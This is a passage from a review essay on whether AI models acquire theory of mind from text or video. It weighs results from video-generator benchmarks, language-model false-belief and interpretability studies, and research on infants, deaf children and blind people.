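| Wan 2.6 | 39.0 | 59.9 | 4.3 |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 29.3 | 52.9 | 4.3 |
| Wan 2.2 | 28.7 | 54.0 | 4.4 |
| CogVideoX | 27.7 | 54.2 | 4.0 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 23.0 | 68.3 | 4.5 |
| LongCat-Video | 22.2 | 65.1 | 4.6 |
| Runway Gen-4 | 18.6 | 49.4 | 3.9 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 13.0 | 32.5 | 3.8 |
| LTX-2.3 | 11.9 | 58.7 | 4.5 |

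A high plausibility score doesn't mean that a generator gets the action right. LTX-2.3 has one of the highest plausibility scores but the lowest score for actions. One possible reason is that a video in which the man just stands beside the box is plausible and leaves the scene intact.

Li and colleagues call one common mistake "omniscient bias". The people in the videos act on where things really are, which the picture shows, instead of on what the prompt says they believe. In the keys scene, the woman would go to the shelf.

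But omniscient bias can't be the main reason for the lowest scores. A generator that always showed people acting on the true state of the world would score 50%, because it would get the true-belief prompt in each pair right and the false-belief prompt wrong. Ten of the eleven generators scored below 50% overall, so many of their videos probably showed neither of the two actions the judge was checking for. Beliefs also weren't much harder than desires for the best generator, Veo 3.1, which got 58.3% of the belief prompts right, 58.6% of the perception prompts and 61.6% of the desire prompts.

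The paper also reports how often each generator got both prompts in a pair right. This would be a better test, since a generator that ignores the mental state can't pass it, but the figures don't fit the table. Wan 2.6 is reported to get both prompts right in 51.1% of pairs. If the pairs covered all 744 prompts, its accuracy would have to be at least 51.1%, but the table gives 39.0%. Kling's figures have the same problem, with 50.0% of pairs and 47.2% of prompts. The pair analysis also can't have covered all 372 pairs, because no whole number of pairs out of 372 gives Veo 3.1's reported 54.2%. The percentages would fit a sample of about 48 pairs.

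In a further breakdown, Wan 2.2 got both the action and the scene right in 34.8% of its videos, but in the table it got the action right in only 28.7%. The table's figure is safer to use because, according to the paper, the table's percentages cover all prompts. The table doesn't show how often a generator changed its video because the belief had changed.

### Video generators that have to work it out

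*SVBench* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite kind of prompt, which describes what people visibly do and leaves out their mental states. In one prompt, a woman keeps reaching for a pen under a table while a boy watches from nearby. A good video shows the boy helping her.

The prompts come from thirty classic psychology experiments. The Sally-Anne test is one of them, but its sequence of events is too long for a clip of five to ten seconds. The main evaluation therefore uses fifteen shorter tasks, none of which comes from the benchmark's category for reasoning about mental states. Each task has three prompts at each of three difficulty levels, for a total of 135 prompts. The eight generators' overall scores ranged from 27.6% for LTX to 79.6% for Sora 2 Pro, with Veo 3.1 second at 72.4%.

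Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each video by answering five yes-or-no questions, one of which was only whether the video looked plausible, so these scores are not the percentage of videos that got the social situation right. In one task, a man was supposed to follow a woman's gaze to a drawer. The video showed the two talking to each other instead and still earned one point out of five. Ten people who graded 160 of the videos were stricter than Gemini on the two questions that were most about reasoning, so the published scores probably overstate how well the generators did.

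The task closest to the keys scene is about helping someone in a way that takes account of what they have seen. Sora 2 Pro scored 84.4% on it and Veo 3.1 scored 53.3%, while the other six scored between 17.8% and 42.2%. Veo 3.1 scored 100% on a task about showing concern for someone, so it may be better at showing a reaction to visible distress than a reaction to what another person has or hasn't seen. But each task has only nine prompts, so this comparison is rough. Peng and colleagues conclude that even the strongest generators fail systematically at inferences about beliefs. Their fifteen main tasks don't support this conclusion, because none of them is a false-belief test.

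### How language models do on false-belief stories

Language models have improved a great deal on false-belief tests. In Kosinski's 2024 study, GPT-4 solved about as many of forty newly written stories as six-year-old children do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models*. But in 2023 Ullman had shown that small changes to a story could easily mislead the earlier GPT-3.5. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 failed to take this into account.

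Later tests automated such changes. Sclar and colleagues generated stories in which characters come and go, talk and move objects, and searched for the ones hardest for models. GPT-4o got 9% of these right and Llama 3.1 70B got none. Sahin, Webb and Frankland cite this result in a 2026 paper and add that adults sometimes fail on altered stories too.

All of those models are now well out of date. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include a test of the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to let what you know affect your judgement of what someone else believes. GPT-5 gave a probability of almost 100% to the container where the character believed the object was, and 0% to the one that actually held it. It did so at low, medium and high reasoning settings, and its answers followed the same pattern when the story came with images. GPT-4o's answers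 varied a lot between conditions.

On the false-belief questions in *OmniToM* (2026), GPT-5 scored 89 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96, while two smaller open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 8B, scored about 50. So text training doesn't guarantee success. Size probably matters, and the further training that each company gives its models may matter too.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that models that reason before answering do better on altered stories, although they still fail some. It also found that these models sometimes write that a story is a classic false-belief test, so some of their success may come from recognising the test, which appears in many textbooks and papers. Recognising the test can also lead to mistakes. One model reasoned that a written label could shape a person's belief even when it contradicted what that person had just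 done, which is closer to the lesson of the standard story than to how people behave.

Creating a false belief is harder than identifying one. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to act so that someone would come to believe a particular thing. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about a sixth as high when that belief was false as when it was true. For example, a 90% success rate with true beliefs would correspond to about 60% with false ones. People also found false beliefs significantly harder to create.

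### How a language model keeps track of what someone missed

A right answer could come from tracking beliefs or from a memorised pattern. To find out which, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, looked inside three open models while they read simple stories. In these, two people in a busy restaurant each fill a container that nobody can see into, and the model has to answer a question such as what Bob believes the cup contains. They propose that the models work as follows:

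1. While reading, the model gives each person, container and drink a marker for whether it came first or second.
2. At the word for each drink, it stores the markers of the person and the container that go with it.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the cup, the model looks back for the drink stored with their markers and retrieves that drink's own marker.
4. It looks back again to turn this marker into a word, such as "coffee".

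The best evidence comes from swapping activations between stories. Suppose the right answer is "coffee" in one story and "tea" in another. The researchers copied the activations at the final token from the tea story into the coffee story. Llama 3 70B answered "tea" when they did this in late layers, but "beer" when they did it in middle layers. Beer was the first drink in the coffee story, just as tea was the first drink in the tea story. The middle layers must therefore have held something like "the first drink" instead of the word "tea", which would not happen if the model had memorised the answer.

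When a story states that Bob can observe Carla, the model creates another marker and uses it to add Carla's actions to Bob's beliefs. These stories include a sentence about who can see whom, but in the keys scene a video model would have to work that out from the position of the window and the direction of the woman's gaze. Prakash and colleagues also ran their experiments only on stories that the models answered correctly, so the mechanism explains how the models reach correct answers but doesn't show how often they do so.

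*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) tests whether the mechanism is used only for reasoning about minds. It compares three kinds of problem, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B. In the first, a character looks away while something moves. In the second, a photograph shows where something was before it moved. The third is Python code that either copies a list, so that the copy keeps its old values when the original changes, or gives the original list a second name. In each case, the model has to work out whether a record of the world is out of date.

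The researchers swapped the outputs of individual attention heads, the parts of the network that fetch information from earlier tokens, and measured how much each swap shifted the answer. One group of heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, responded to whether the record was out of date. Another group, in later layers, fetched the answer. Across all 1,920 heads, changing whether the record was out of date had similar effects for beliefs and photographs (a correlation of 0.76) and for beliefs and code (0.87).

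The "out of date" signal also carried over from one kind of problem to another. Adding the signal from the photograph problems to the belief stories shifted the model's answer slightly more than adding the belief stories' own signal did. The signal from the code problems had about three quarters of the belief signal's effect on those stories. The belief signal worked less well on code problems, where it had only 36% of the code signal's effect. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has a mechanism just for beliefs. They note that people seem to have one, since one region of the human brain responds substantially more to false beliefs than to false photographs.

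This complicates the case for text, which depends on writers having beliefs and describing them. If much of the skill is a general ability to keep an old value separate from a new one, a model could have learned part of it from code, which doesn't describe anyone's mind. The experiment can't show whether this happened because it didn't vary the training data. Video also contains some outdated records, such as a photograph of a room that someone has since redecorated, but a video model may rarely need them to predict the next few seconds.

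### Vision-language models and first-person video

Vision-language models should be able to combine what a video shows with what a language model has learned about people. *EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,039 multiple-choice questions about footage from head-worn cameras. The questions cover what the camera wearer wants, believes and will do next. *Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the questions to newer models, which saw 24 frames of each video and no written description. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

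| | Goal | Belief | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (last 30 seconds of video) | 88 | 72 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 46.7 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 86.9 | 35.6 | 31.1 |
| The same model after intervention | 88.9 | 42.0 | 37.6 |
| LLaVA-Next-Video 7B | 61.5 | 38.9 | 24.0 |
| The same model after intervention | 74.5 | 45.3 | 29.7 |
| Guessing | 33 | 25 | 25 |

The gap between goals and beliefs is weaker evidence than it seems that beliefs are harder to infer from video, because the design of the questions widens it. Goals such as sewing a piece of cloth are broad, and a few frames can be enough to identify them. The answer options for questions about beliefs and actions are all compatible with the true goal, so knowing the goal doesn't help to choose between them.

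The beliefs usually aren't false. Most are about the state of an object or the progress of a task, such as the belief that a thread is too thick for a needle. GPT-4 Turbo read notes that people had written about each video, including what happened next, and proposed a belief that would explain what happened. Nobody asked the camera wearers what they believed. A video model is therefore scored on whether it agrees with GPT-4 Turbo's interpretation, and even the human participants agreed with it only about 70% of the time.

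The same study compared frames with written notes as input. Language models that read the notes got the best scores on beliefs and actions, though these were only slightly above 50%. When the input covered only the last moment of the video, models did better with frames than with notes. In one case, the notes left out that the camera wearer was reaching for the scissors. But when the input covered a longer stretch of video, scores improved more with notes than with frames, partly because a video model received the same number of frames regardless of length.

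Liu and colleagues also tried to improve two of the models by adjusting their activations. One adjustment made the models rely more on the picture. The other moved their activations away from those for wrong answers and towards those for right ones. The first alone helped a lot with LLaVA's answers about goals but hardly changed either model's score on beliefs, where nearly all the improvement came from the second. This could mean the models had enough visual information but used it badly. However, the researchers learned the second adjustment from 30% of the questions in the same benchmark, so it may partly reflect how GPT-4 Turbo phrases right and wrong answers.

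*SocialReasonBench* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast using clips from a video game with a branching story. Vision-language models were fairly good at recognising characters' intentions but worse at working out what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. Predicting a mistaken person's action is a related problem, because it requires working out what would make sense if the world were still as the person last saw it.

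### Writing the belief down

*Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) begins with a scene much like the keys scene, in which someone moves a woman's mug to a cabinet while she looks away. Fei and Zhao argue that a world model should keep a record of what each person believes, wants and feels alongside its record of where things are. To test this, they built a system that has a language model write down both records and work out what the person can perceive. The model then simulates the result of six possible actions and chooses the most likely action.

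The researchers tested the system with eight language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 448 short scenes. The models averaged 63.3% when they answered directly, 74.6% when they reasoned step by step first and 87.9% with the full system. People scored 98.5%. Removing the mental record from the full system lowered the average to 75.8%, and all eight models scored lower. Removing the physical record lowered the average more, to 71.4%.

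Writing down people's mental states helps a language model predict what they will do. What it writes down includes emotions, relationships and social rules as well as beliefs, and the experiment doesn't show how much the beliefs contribute. It also doesn't show that video training fails, because none of the eight models learned mainly from video.

One result compares scores on text and video scenes. It tests how a language model handles different inputs, not what a model learns from video, because the system turned each video into selected frames and a transcript before the language model saw it. When GPT-5.6 Sol answered directly, it scored 70.8% on text scenes and 64.8% on video scenes. When it wrote out the two records first, it scored 87.6% and 87.3%. Fei and Zhao conclude that an explicit record closes the gap between text and video. However, only 28 of the scenes were videos, so each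 is worth about 3.6 points and the original gap amounts to fewer than two videos. The text scenes also told different stories from the videos.

### Why a wrong video is weak evidence about video training

GPT-5 gets a false-belief story right almost every time, while Veo 3.1 shows the right action for about 59% of the prompts in MindWorldBench. The two results differ in too many ways besides text versus video training to show that models learn about beliefs from text but not from video.

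Both systems received the belief in words, so a generator's success or failure may come from its text-reading component. MindWorldBench also doesn't require a generator to work out the belief from what the person saw, which is presumably the hardest part of the problem for a video model.

The generator has to draw the action as well as infer it. If it infers the right action with probability $p_i$ and draws an action it has inferred with probability $p_d$, its score is roughly $p_i \times p_d$. Researchers could measure $p_d$ by giving it the same picture and asking for a man opening the box. If Veo 3.1 managed that 65% of the time, its score of 59.5% would mean that it had inferred the right action about 92% of the time. If it managed that 95% of the time, it would have inferred the right action about 63% of the time. Li and colleagues report no such control.

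Finally, a language model often chooses between only two places, so it would be right half the time by guessing. A video generator can also show the woman sitting down, making tea or looking out of the window, all of which count as wrong.

A fairer test would give both kinds of model the same choice. Researchers could compute the surprise score for both versions of the keys scene, with the same two endings in each, and subtract one from the other. For a video model, $E$ is still the prediction error, and for a language model it would be the negative log probability of the written ending. The result would be

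$$D = (E_{\text{shelf}} - E_{\text{drawer}})_{\text{missed}} - (E_{\text{shelf}} - E_{\text{drawer}})_{\text{saw}}.$$

A positive $D$ means that the model expects the drawer more strongly when she missed the move than when she saw it. Any extra error from a longer walk largely cancels out, and a model that always predicts that people return to where they put things scores zero.

The test needs no prompt and doesn't require the model to draw anything. It would work for an encoder such as V-JEPA 2 if the encoder could process clips long enough to include the move. It would also work for a generator that can continue a clip with an empty prompt, like the one that Bang and colleagues compared with brain scans. The written version should record only the visible events, such as that the woman stood at the window or faced the garden wall, and leave out whether she saw the move.

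## Learning about minds without language or without sight: infants, deaf children and blind people

Babies look like an easy counterexample to the case for text. The argument has three steps:

1. Infants expect people to pursue goals long before they can speak.
2. They learn this by watching people.
3. Watching is therefore enough, and a model trained on video could learn the same thing.

The argument is about goals. Applying it to the keys scene would also require evidence that infants keep track of what people believe, which is much harder to find.

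### What infants expect, and when

The experiments with reaching hands and jumping circles support the first step well. Infants between five and twelve months looked longer when an agent acted against its apparent goal. But a baby can notice that an ending is odd without having predicted a different one. Elsner and Adam (2021) report in *Infants’ Goal Prediction for Simple Action Events* that infants start looking ahead to the goal of an unfinished action at about six months, though mainly when the action is familiar.

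Findings conflict on whether one-year-olds still look ahead to a hand's usual goal after two objects swap places. An influential 2012 study reported that 11-month-olds expect the hand to reach for the same object in its new place. Ganglmayer (2019) describes experiments from two labs in which infants of about that age expected the hand to take its old path. A video model's surprise score always depends on a prediction made in advance, so it may be a harder test than measuring how long a baby looks after the event.

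Infants' understanding of helping is also in doubt. In a well-known 2007 study, babies watched a character try and fail to climb a hill, then preferred a character that had helped it up to one that had pushed it down. ManyBabies, a network of labs that repeats infant experiments, tested this again in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). Of the 567 infants analysed, from 37 labs, 49% chose the helper, about what chance would give. The infants may still have understood what the climber wanted, since a baby can recognise a goal without preferring whoever helps with it.

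### Learned or innate?

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that humans start life with core knowledge, a small set of systems for reasoning about basic domains such as objects, agents and number. On this view, babies don't have to learn from scratch that objects move according to physical rules and agents pursue goals. If that is right, the second step of the argument fails, and we can't learn anything from infants about what video alone can teach. A video model starts training with random parameters and none of this knowledge.

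*Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reviews several rival theories. Csibra and Gergely propose that infants interpret movements with a simple theory of rational action, which assumes that agents reach their goals by the most efficient available means and doesn't require infants to know anything about beliefs. Ruffman proposes that infants at first only detect regularities in behaviour, using general statistical learning. This proposal is the most favourable to video models, because they detect regularities too. But Ruffman also thinks that children later come to understand mental states partly through their own growing language and through hearing their mothers talk about such states.

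Looking times can't easily settle the dispute. Margoni and colleagues point out that we typically learn little about how infants acquired an expectation by showing that they have it at a certain age. A six-month-old has already spent over a thousand hours awake, often with people in view.

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes innate content, such as a concept of an object, from innate learning machinery, such as an objective or an architecture. A baby might inherit a way of learning that quickly picks out agents, without inheriting any concept of a goal. In that case, a learner with the right machinery could acquire the concept by watching, even if V-JEPA 2 could not.

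Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, measured how much labeling each actor as animate or inanimate helps a network learn how actors behave. They showed networks short sequences of pictures in which an actor visited one of two objects and the objects then swapped places. Animate actors, such as a girl, always went back to the same object, while inanimate ones, such as a suitcase, always returned to the same place. One network received the labels, with no explanation of what they meant. The other had to learn the distinction from the sequences alone.

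| Test | With the label | Without the label |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar actors, 320 training sequences | 100% | About 80% |
| Familiar actors, 1,280 training sequences | 100% | 87% |
| New actors, after seeing how each one behaves | 100% | 65% |

The label was a very large hint, because it determined the right rule in every sequence. The network without it could do fairly well on familiar actors by memorising which rule each one followed, but it did much worse with new ones. The experiment shows how a concept that infants have early, whether inherited or learned, could speed up later learning about goals. It doesn't show that a network can't acquire the concept from enough video. The prediction network also received a list of what was in each picture instead of the picture itself.

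### Infants do more than watch

The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that infants build their understanding of objects by acting on them, and found that babies under eight or nine months usually don't search for an object they have seen someone hide. But in the drawbridge experiments that Margoni and colleagues review, some infants as young as three and a half months looked longer when a screen seemed to pass through a hidden box. Babies of that age can barely reach for things, so they probably didn't learn to expect the box to block the screen by handling objects. They could have learned it by watching, or been born expecting it.

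Interaction may matter more for learning about people. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) propose that children first understand beliefs practically, while dealing directly with someone who is misinformed, and that only at preschool age can they step back and judge what a mistaken person thinks. Suppose a toddler sees her mother search the drawer, points to the shelf, and hears "Oh, I thought they were in here." The toddler has tested a guess about what her mother didn't know. A model trained on a recording of this exchange couldn't choose when to point or find out what would have happened if the toddler hadn't pointed.

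Infants also hear people talk from birth, and before it, so a baby who can't yet speak has not learned without language.

### False beliefs in infancy

For goals, the evidence from infants is good but its origin is disputed. For beliefs, the evidence itself is now in doubt.

This research began with an experiment that Onishi and Baillargeon published in 2005, which *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes. Infants of 15 months watched a woman leave a toy in one place, and the toy moved while she was away. When she came back, the infants looked longer if she searched the toy's new location than if she searched where she had left it. In the keys scene, they would be more surprised to see the woman go to the shelf. If the infants did expect her to act on a false belief, children can apply the idea of false belief years before they pass the spoken version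 of the test, which most do at about four.

Other researchers have suggested simpler explanations. Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020), in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, replaced the person who had seen the object hidden with someone who had not. Infants aged 16 months responded as if the newcomer shared the first person's belief. They may have remembered where someone had last seen the object without tracking who had seen it there.

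Another possibility is that infants who seem to predict a person's mistaken search are themselves misremembering where the object is. *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* used widening pupils as a sign of surprise. After another person had missed an object being moved, 18-month-olds showed surprise when the object reappeared at its old location. Nine-month-olds showed the opposite pattern, as if their memory of where the object was had shifted towards the other person's.

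Attempts to repeat the findings have often failed. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) could not reproduce an earlier looking-time result with 18-month-olds. They suggest that infants this age may notice whether someone knows something without representing that person's false beliefs. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four tests that measured belief tracking in different ways. Two tests did not replicate earlier results, and the other two gave limited evidence that depended on the order in which children saw the outcomes. Children's results on the four tests were not systematically related, which would be surprising if all four measured the same ability.

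Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated one of the most influential experiments, with two of the original researchers on the team. Each child saw a woman watch a puppet hide a ball in one of two boxes. While she was turned away, the puppet removed the ball from the scene. When she turned back, an eye tracker recorded whether the child looked first towards the box where the woman should have expected the ball to be. Because the ball was gone, the child couldn't get the answer right or wrong by looking at its real location.

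Kampis and colleagues tested 160 two-year-olds and excluded 70, mostly for looking away. Of the remaining 90, only 49 looked to the correct side in a practice trial where the woman knew where the ball was. Of those 49, 22 looked to the correct side when she was mistaken about its location. Both results are close to chance. Most infants can't have been predicting the woman's actions even when she was right, so the researchers conclude that the experiment doesn't show whether two-year-olds understand false beliefs.

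ManyBabies therefore started with a simpler test of whether people look ahead differently when an agent knows where something is and when the agent doesn't. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025), the 703 adults did, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference. This null result is more informative than the one with the ball, because toddlers in the pilot studies had anticipated actions from goals. It doesn't support the suggestion that toddlers track knowledge and ignorance, although Schuwerk and colleagues say the toddlers may have had the ability and failed to show it.

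Infants are no longer a settled example of learning about false beliefs by watching alone, though a failed replication doesn't prove that they lack the ability.

### Deaf children who learn to sign late

Most deaf children have hearing parents who don't know a sign language when the child is born. These children see people act all day but may have few real conversations until they start school or get hearing devices. Deaf children with signing parents have conversations from the start. Comparing the two groups helps separate the effect of deafness from the effect of missing out on language.

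According to Meristo and Surian, this research began in 1995, when Peterson and Siegal gave two versions of the Sally-Anne test to 26 deaf Australian children, who were ten and a half years old on average. An interpreter used signs and speech, and the experimenters acted out the story with toys. Only 35% of the children passed both versions. Two children had deaf parents who signed, and both did well.

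In a second study, published in 1999, Peterson and Siegal used three false-belief tests, each worth one point. One was the Sally-Anne test. In another, children had to say what a friend would think was in a sweets box that held pencils.

| Group | Number | Average age (years and months) | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf, from hearing families, learned to sign late | 34 | 9;4 | 1.44 |
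| Deaf, with a signing deaf relative at home | 11 | 10;3 | 2.73 |
| Moderate to severe hearing loss, used speech | 14 | 9;2 | 2.21 |
| Hearing preschoolers | 21 | 4;6 | 2.52 |

The late signers did worse than hearing children half their age, while the other two deaf groups did about as well as the hearing children. Deafness therefore can't explain the late signers' results. The three deaf groups also did not differ significantly in non-verbal intelligence or in their teachers' ratings of their language. A child with a signing family gets language through sight, and that is evidently enough to do as well as hearing children. The late signers and the native signers both relied heavily on vision, which counts against the idea that the sensory channel itself makes the difference.

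Late signers may also understand beliefs but misunderstand the question. Meristo, Surian and colleagues tested this with a silent cartoon. A cat saw a mouse hide in one of two boxes, and the mouse changed boxes while the cat was away. An eye tracker recorded which box children looked towards when the cat came back. The children, ten with hearing loss and ten without, were just under two years old. All ten hearing children looked first to the box where the cat had last seen the mouse, and none of the ten with hearing loss did. When the cat had a true belief, eight in each group looked to the correct box.

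This perfect split is hard to reconcile with the replication by Kampis and colleagues, in which hearing two-year-olds did no better than chance on a similar task. With ten children in each group, the result should ideally be repeated by another team. Meristo and Strid later found that nine deaf children from signing families did about as well as hearing children on the same cartoon, while thirteen with cochlear implants and hearing families performed at chance. Meristo and Surian warn that the samples were small and that many results from tests of this kind have not replicated.

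Other evidence suggests that the delay isn't just due to trouble understanding the questions. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* cites studies in which language-delayed deaf children were also late to pass false-belief tests designed to use as few words as possible. The children's vocabulary predicted their success, as did their understanding of sentences such as "she thinks that the keys are in the drawer", which can be true even if the keys are somewhere else.

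Children may learn from conversation what people think, which would favour the view that models learn about minds from text. But Meristo and Surian also discuss the possibility that conversation activates an ability children are born with. If so, a model without that ability might gain much less from the same words. The delay may also come from having less contact with people in general, since a child who can't follow a conversation misses more than the words.

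Ongoing conversation seems to matter, as well as an early start in signing. In Estonia and Sweden, Meristo and others tested children aged about 12 who had signed since birth. Those in schools that taught in both sign and speech got 82% on a set of eight tests, the same as hearing children. Those in Estonian schools that relied on speech and lip-reading got 56%, about the same as late signers.

Brain imaging results are similar. Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children*, scanned 33 signing children aged four to twelve, including 12 who were first exposed to American Sign Language up to seven years late. In most people, part of the right temporoparietal junction, a region behind and above the ear, responds more to stories about thoughts than to other stories. This area was less selective in the late signers than in native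 signers of the same age, and its selectivity resembled that of younger children with a similar number of years of language. This supports a link between early language and how the brain processes other people's thoughts, but the study can't show exactly what the late signers had missed, because there were only twelve of them and their histories differed.

### Growing up in Nicaragua without a shared language

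In Nicaragua, deaf children at a new school in Managua began to create a sign language in the late 1970s. The first group had no adult signers to learn from, and later groups learned from the first. In 2009, Pyers and Senghas compared adults and adolescents from the different groups. The first group used fewer words for mental states and did worse on a picture-based false-belief test, even though they were older and had spent more years observing people. Over the next two years, members of the first group whose language developed also got better at the test.

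Morgan and Kegl found a similar difference by the age at which people learned to sign. Ten of eleven people who had learned Nicaraguan Sign Language before the age of ten passed a false-belief test with thought bubbles, compared with four of eleven who had learned it later. The late learners had still learned something about minds, since they described some mental states when they retold a cartoon, but they often left out ignorance and deception.

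In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) studied four deaf adults, aged 26 to 35, who had never acquired a full language. Researchers call them homesigners because they communicated with hearing relatives through gestures that each had developed at home. They had ordinary social lives and plenty of practice at watching people. They are probably the nearest human equivalent to a learner with video and no text, although they also had bodies, relationships and gestures.

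The experimenters taught the false-belief test through experience, with hardly any language. A participant first chose the best of three plates of cookies and found that the four on the fullest plate were fake. Then someone who hadn't seen this came in, and the participant earned money for predicting which plate the newcomer would choose. In a second test, a matchbox turned out to hold a key, and the participant had to predict whether a newcomer would pair the box with a candle or a padlock.

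| Group | Passed the cookie test | Passed the matchbox test |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First group of Nicaraguan signers | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Everyone who failed expected the newcomer to act on the true state of the world. Video generators make the same kind of mistake when they show a man acting on facts he doesn't know.

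The adult homesigners could all say what someone on the other side of a card was looking at. They also did as well as the other groups when they had to remember what an old photograph showed after the scene had changed, but they could not do the same with a person's outdated belief. Language models, by contrast, seem to use many of the same mechanisms for outdated photographs and outdated beliefs.

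Four homesigners are too few for a firm conclusion. Half of the Spanish speakers also failed the cookie test, so growing up with a full language doesn't guarantee success. If homesigners were equally likely to fail, all four would do so by chance one time in sixteen. But together with the other Nicaraguan studies, the homesigners' results suggest that years of watching and dealing with people may not be enough to learn to predict what a mistaken person will do. This study didn't test what people learn about goals by watching.

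### People blind from birth

Blind people are the reverse case, because they have language but can't watch anyone. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe tested a small group of adults blind from birth in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases of Theory of Mind* (2009). Participants in a brain scanner listened to stories about people's beliefs or about physical records such as photographs, then answered questions about them. Stories about beliefs activated the same network of regions in blind and sighted adults, including the right temporoparietal junction. In a second experiment, this network responded similarly in blind participants to stories about what characters had seen and stories about what they had heard.

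So people don't need to see others act to develop a typical brain response to other people's beliefs, even beliefs that come from seeing. The results support the view that language can make up for missing vision here, but they don't show that language alone is enough. Blind children also touch people, hear them move and notice how they respond, and the brain regions involved may be partly innate. A language model that has only read about people has much less to go on. Similar brain activity in adults also doesn't rule out slower development in childhood, and Peterson, Peterson and Webb reported in 2000 that blind children tend to pass false-belief tests late.

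For understanding false beliefs, then, early access to language seems to matter more than sight. This supports part of the case for training on text, though children, unlike models trained on text, get their language mostly from people who answer them.

### Models trained on what children see

Researchers can exclude the effects of innate concepts and interaction by training a model on footage from children's head cameras. If the model learned to expect agents to pursue goals, that would be good evidence that this can be learned by watching. Such footage contains plenty of people. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) mentions an early collection of 143 hours in which infants see mostly faces at first and mostly hands as they get older.

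The December 2025 study *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of recordings from three children between 6 and 32 months old. On IntPhys 2, the model did about as badly as V-JEPA 2, which had learned from more than 3,000 times as much footage. The paper suggests that models may also need information about the child's own movements, because children can compare what they do with what they then see. The experiment didn't test this, since it didn't include a model with movement data.

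Xu and Cai trained their small V-JEPA model on BabyView, a larger collection of about 868 hours. Early in training, the model's surprise scores for the whole frame and for the area of the violation often disagreed. It was right on only 44% of pairs by the whole-frame score and 47% by the area score. By the end of training, the two scores agreed on about 89% of pairs, but accuracy was still near 50% on the same benchmark and had risen only to the mid-fifties on an easier one.

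The model trained on SAYCam shows why the location of surprise matters. On one kind of event, in which an object's path should be continuous, it was right about 80% of the time when Xu and Cai measured surprise across the whole frame, but 54% of the time when they measured only the area of the violation. Much of its apparent success must have come from elsewhere in the picture. Even in the right area, a model's errors can be larger for the possible event than for the impossible one. This happened with three of the four models on one pair, perhaps because only the possible version contained a moving object. In the keys scene, researchers would need to check that any surprise comes from the part of the frame showing the woman, as she changes direction.

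But the weak results don't mean that children's-eye footage contains too little information. Aw and colleagues trained a different model, BabyZWM, on the same 868 hours, about three months of a child's waking life. The model is given one frame and a tenth of the patches from another frame less than half a second later, and has to fill in the rest of the second frame. This requires it to take the appearance of things from the first frame and work out their motion from the few patches of the second.

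Once the model is trained, researchers can change a patch and see what else the model moves. If they shift one patch of a cup and the model moves the whole cup, it is treating the cup as one object. The team also tested short scenes in which a hand pushes, lifts or supports things. BabyZWM was right nearly every time in almost all categories. V-JEPA 2 did worse when trained on the same children's footage, but the ordinary version, trained on internet video, did about as well as BabyZWM. A version of BabyZWM trained on 132 hours of footage from a single child did nearly as well on most tasks. So how a model learns, and how researchers test it, can matter as much as the amount of footage.

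Aw and colleagues see this as a compromise in the dispute over what is innate. The learning procedure and the ways of questioning the model are built in, and the rest comes from experience. But their physics test was fairly easy, because a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting frame was. The test also showed the model where the hand would end up. BabyZWM had to predict what would happen to the cup, but it never had to infer why the hand was reaching for it or predict which of two cups the hand would choose.

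None of these studies tested goals or beliefs. *EgoBabyVLM* lists benchmarks for child-inspired models, which cover mainly vocabulary, grammar and visual reasoning. Poor physics results don't show that a model has failed to learn about goals, because it could learn that hands go to cups without learning that hidden cups continue to exist. These models also process too little video at once to learn about beliefs, since BabyZWM compares two frames and Xu and Cai's model processes about two seconds at a time.

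SAYCam recorded sound as well as pictures, so researchers could use it for an experiment that would be unethical to run on children. They could train one model on the pictures alone and another on the same pictures with the speech the child heard. They could then test both models on silent clips, using people reaching for objects that have changed places to test understanding of goals, and people looking for things that someone has moved to test understanding of false beliefs. If the models did equally well on goals but only the one trained with speech did well on false beliefs, the result would match what the studies of deaf children suggest.

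## Planning: whether video-trained models settle on a route before they show it

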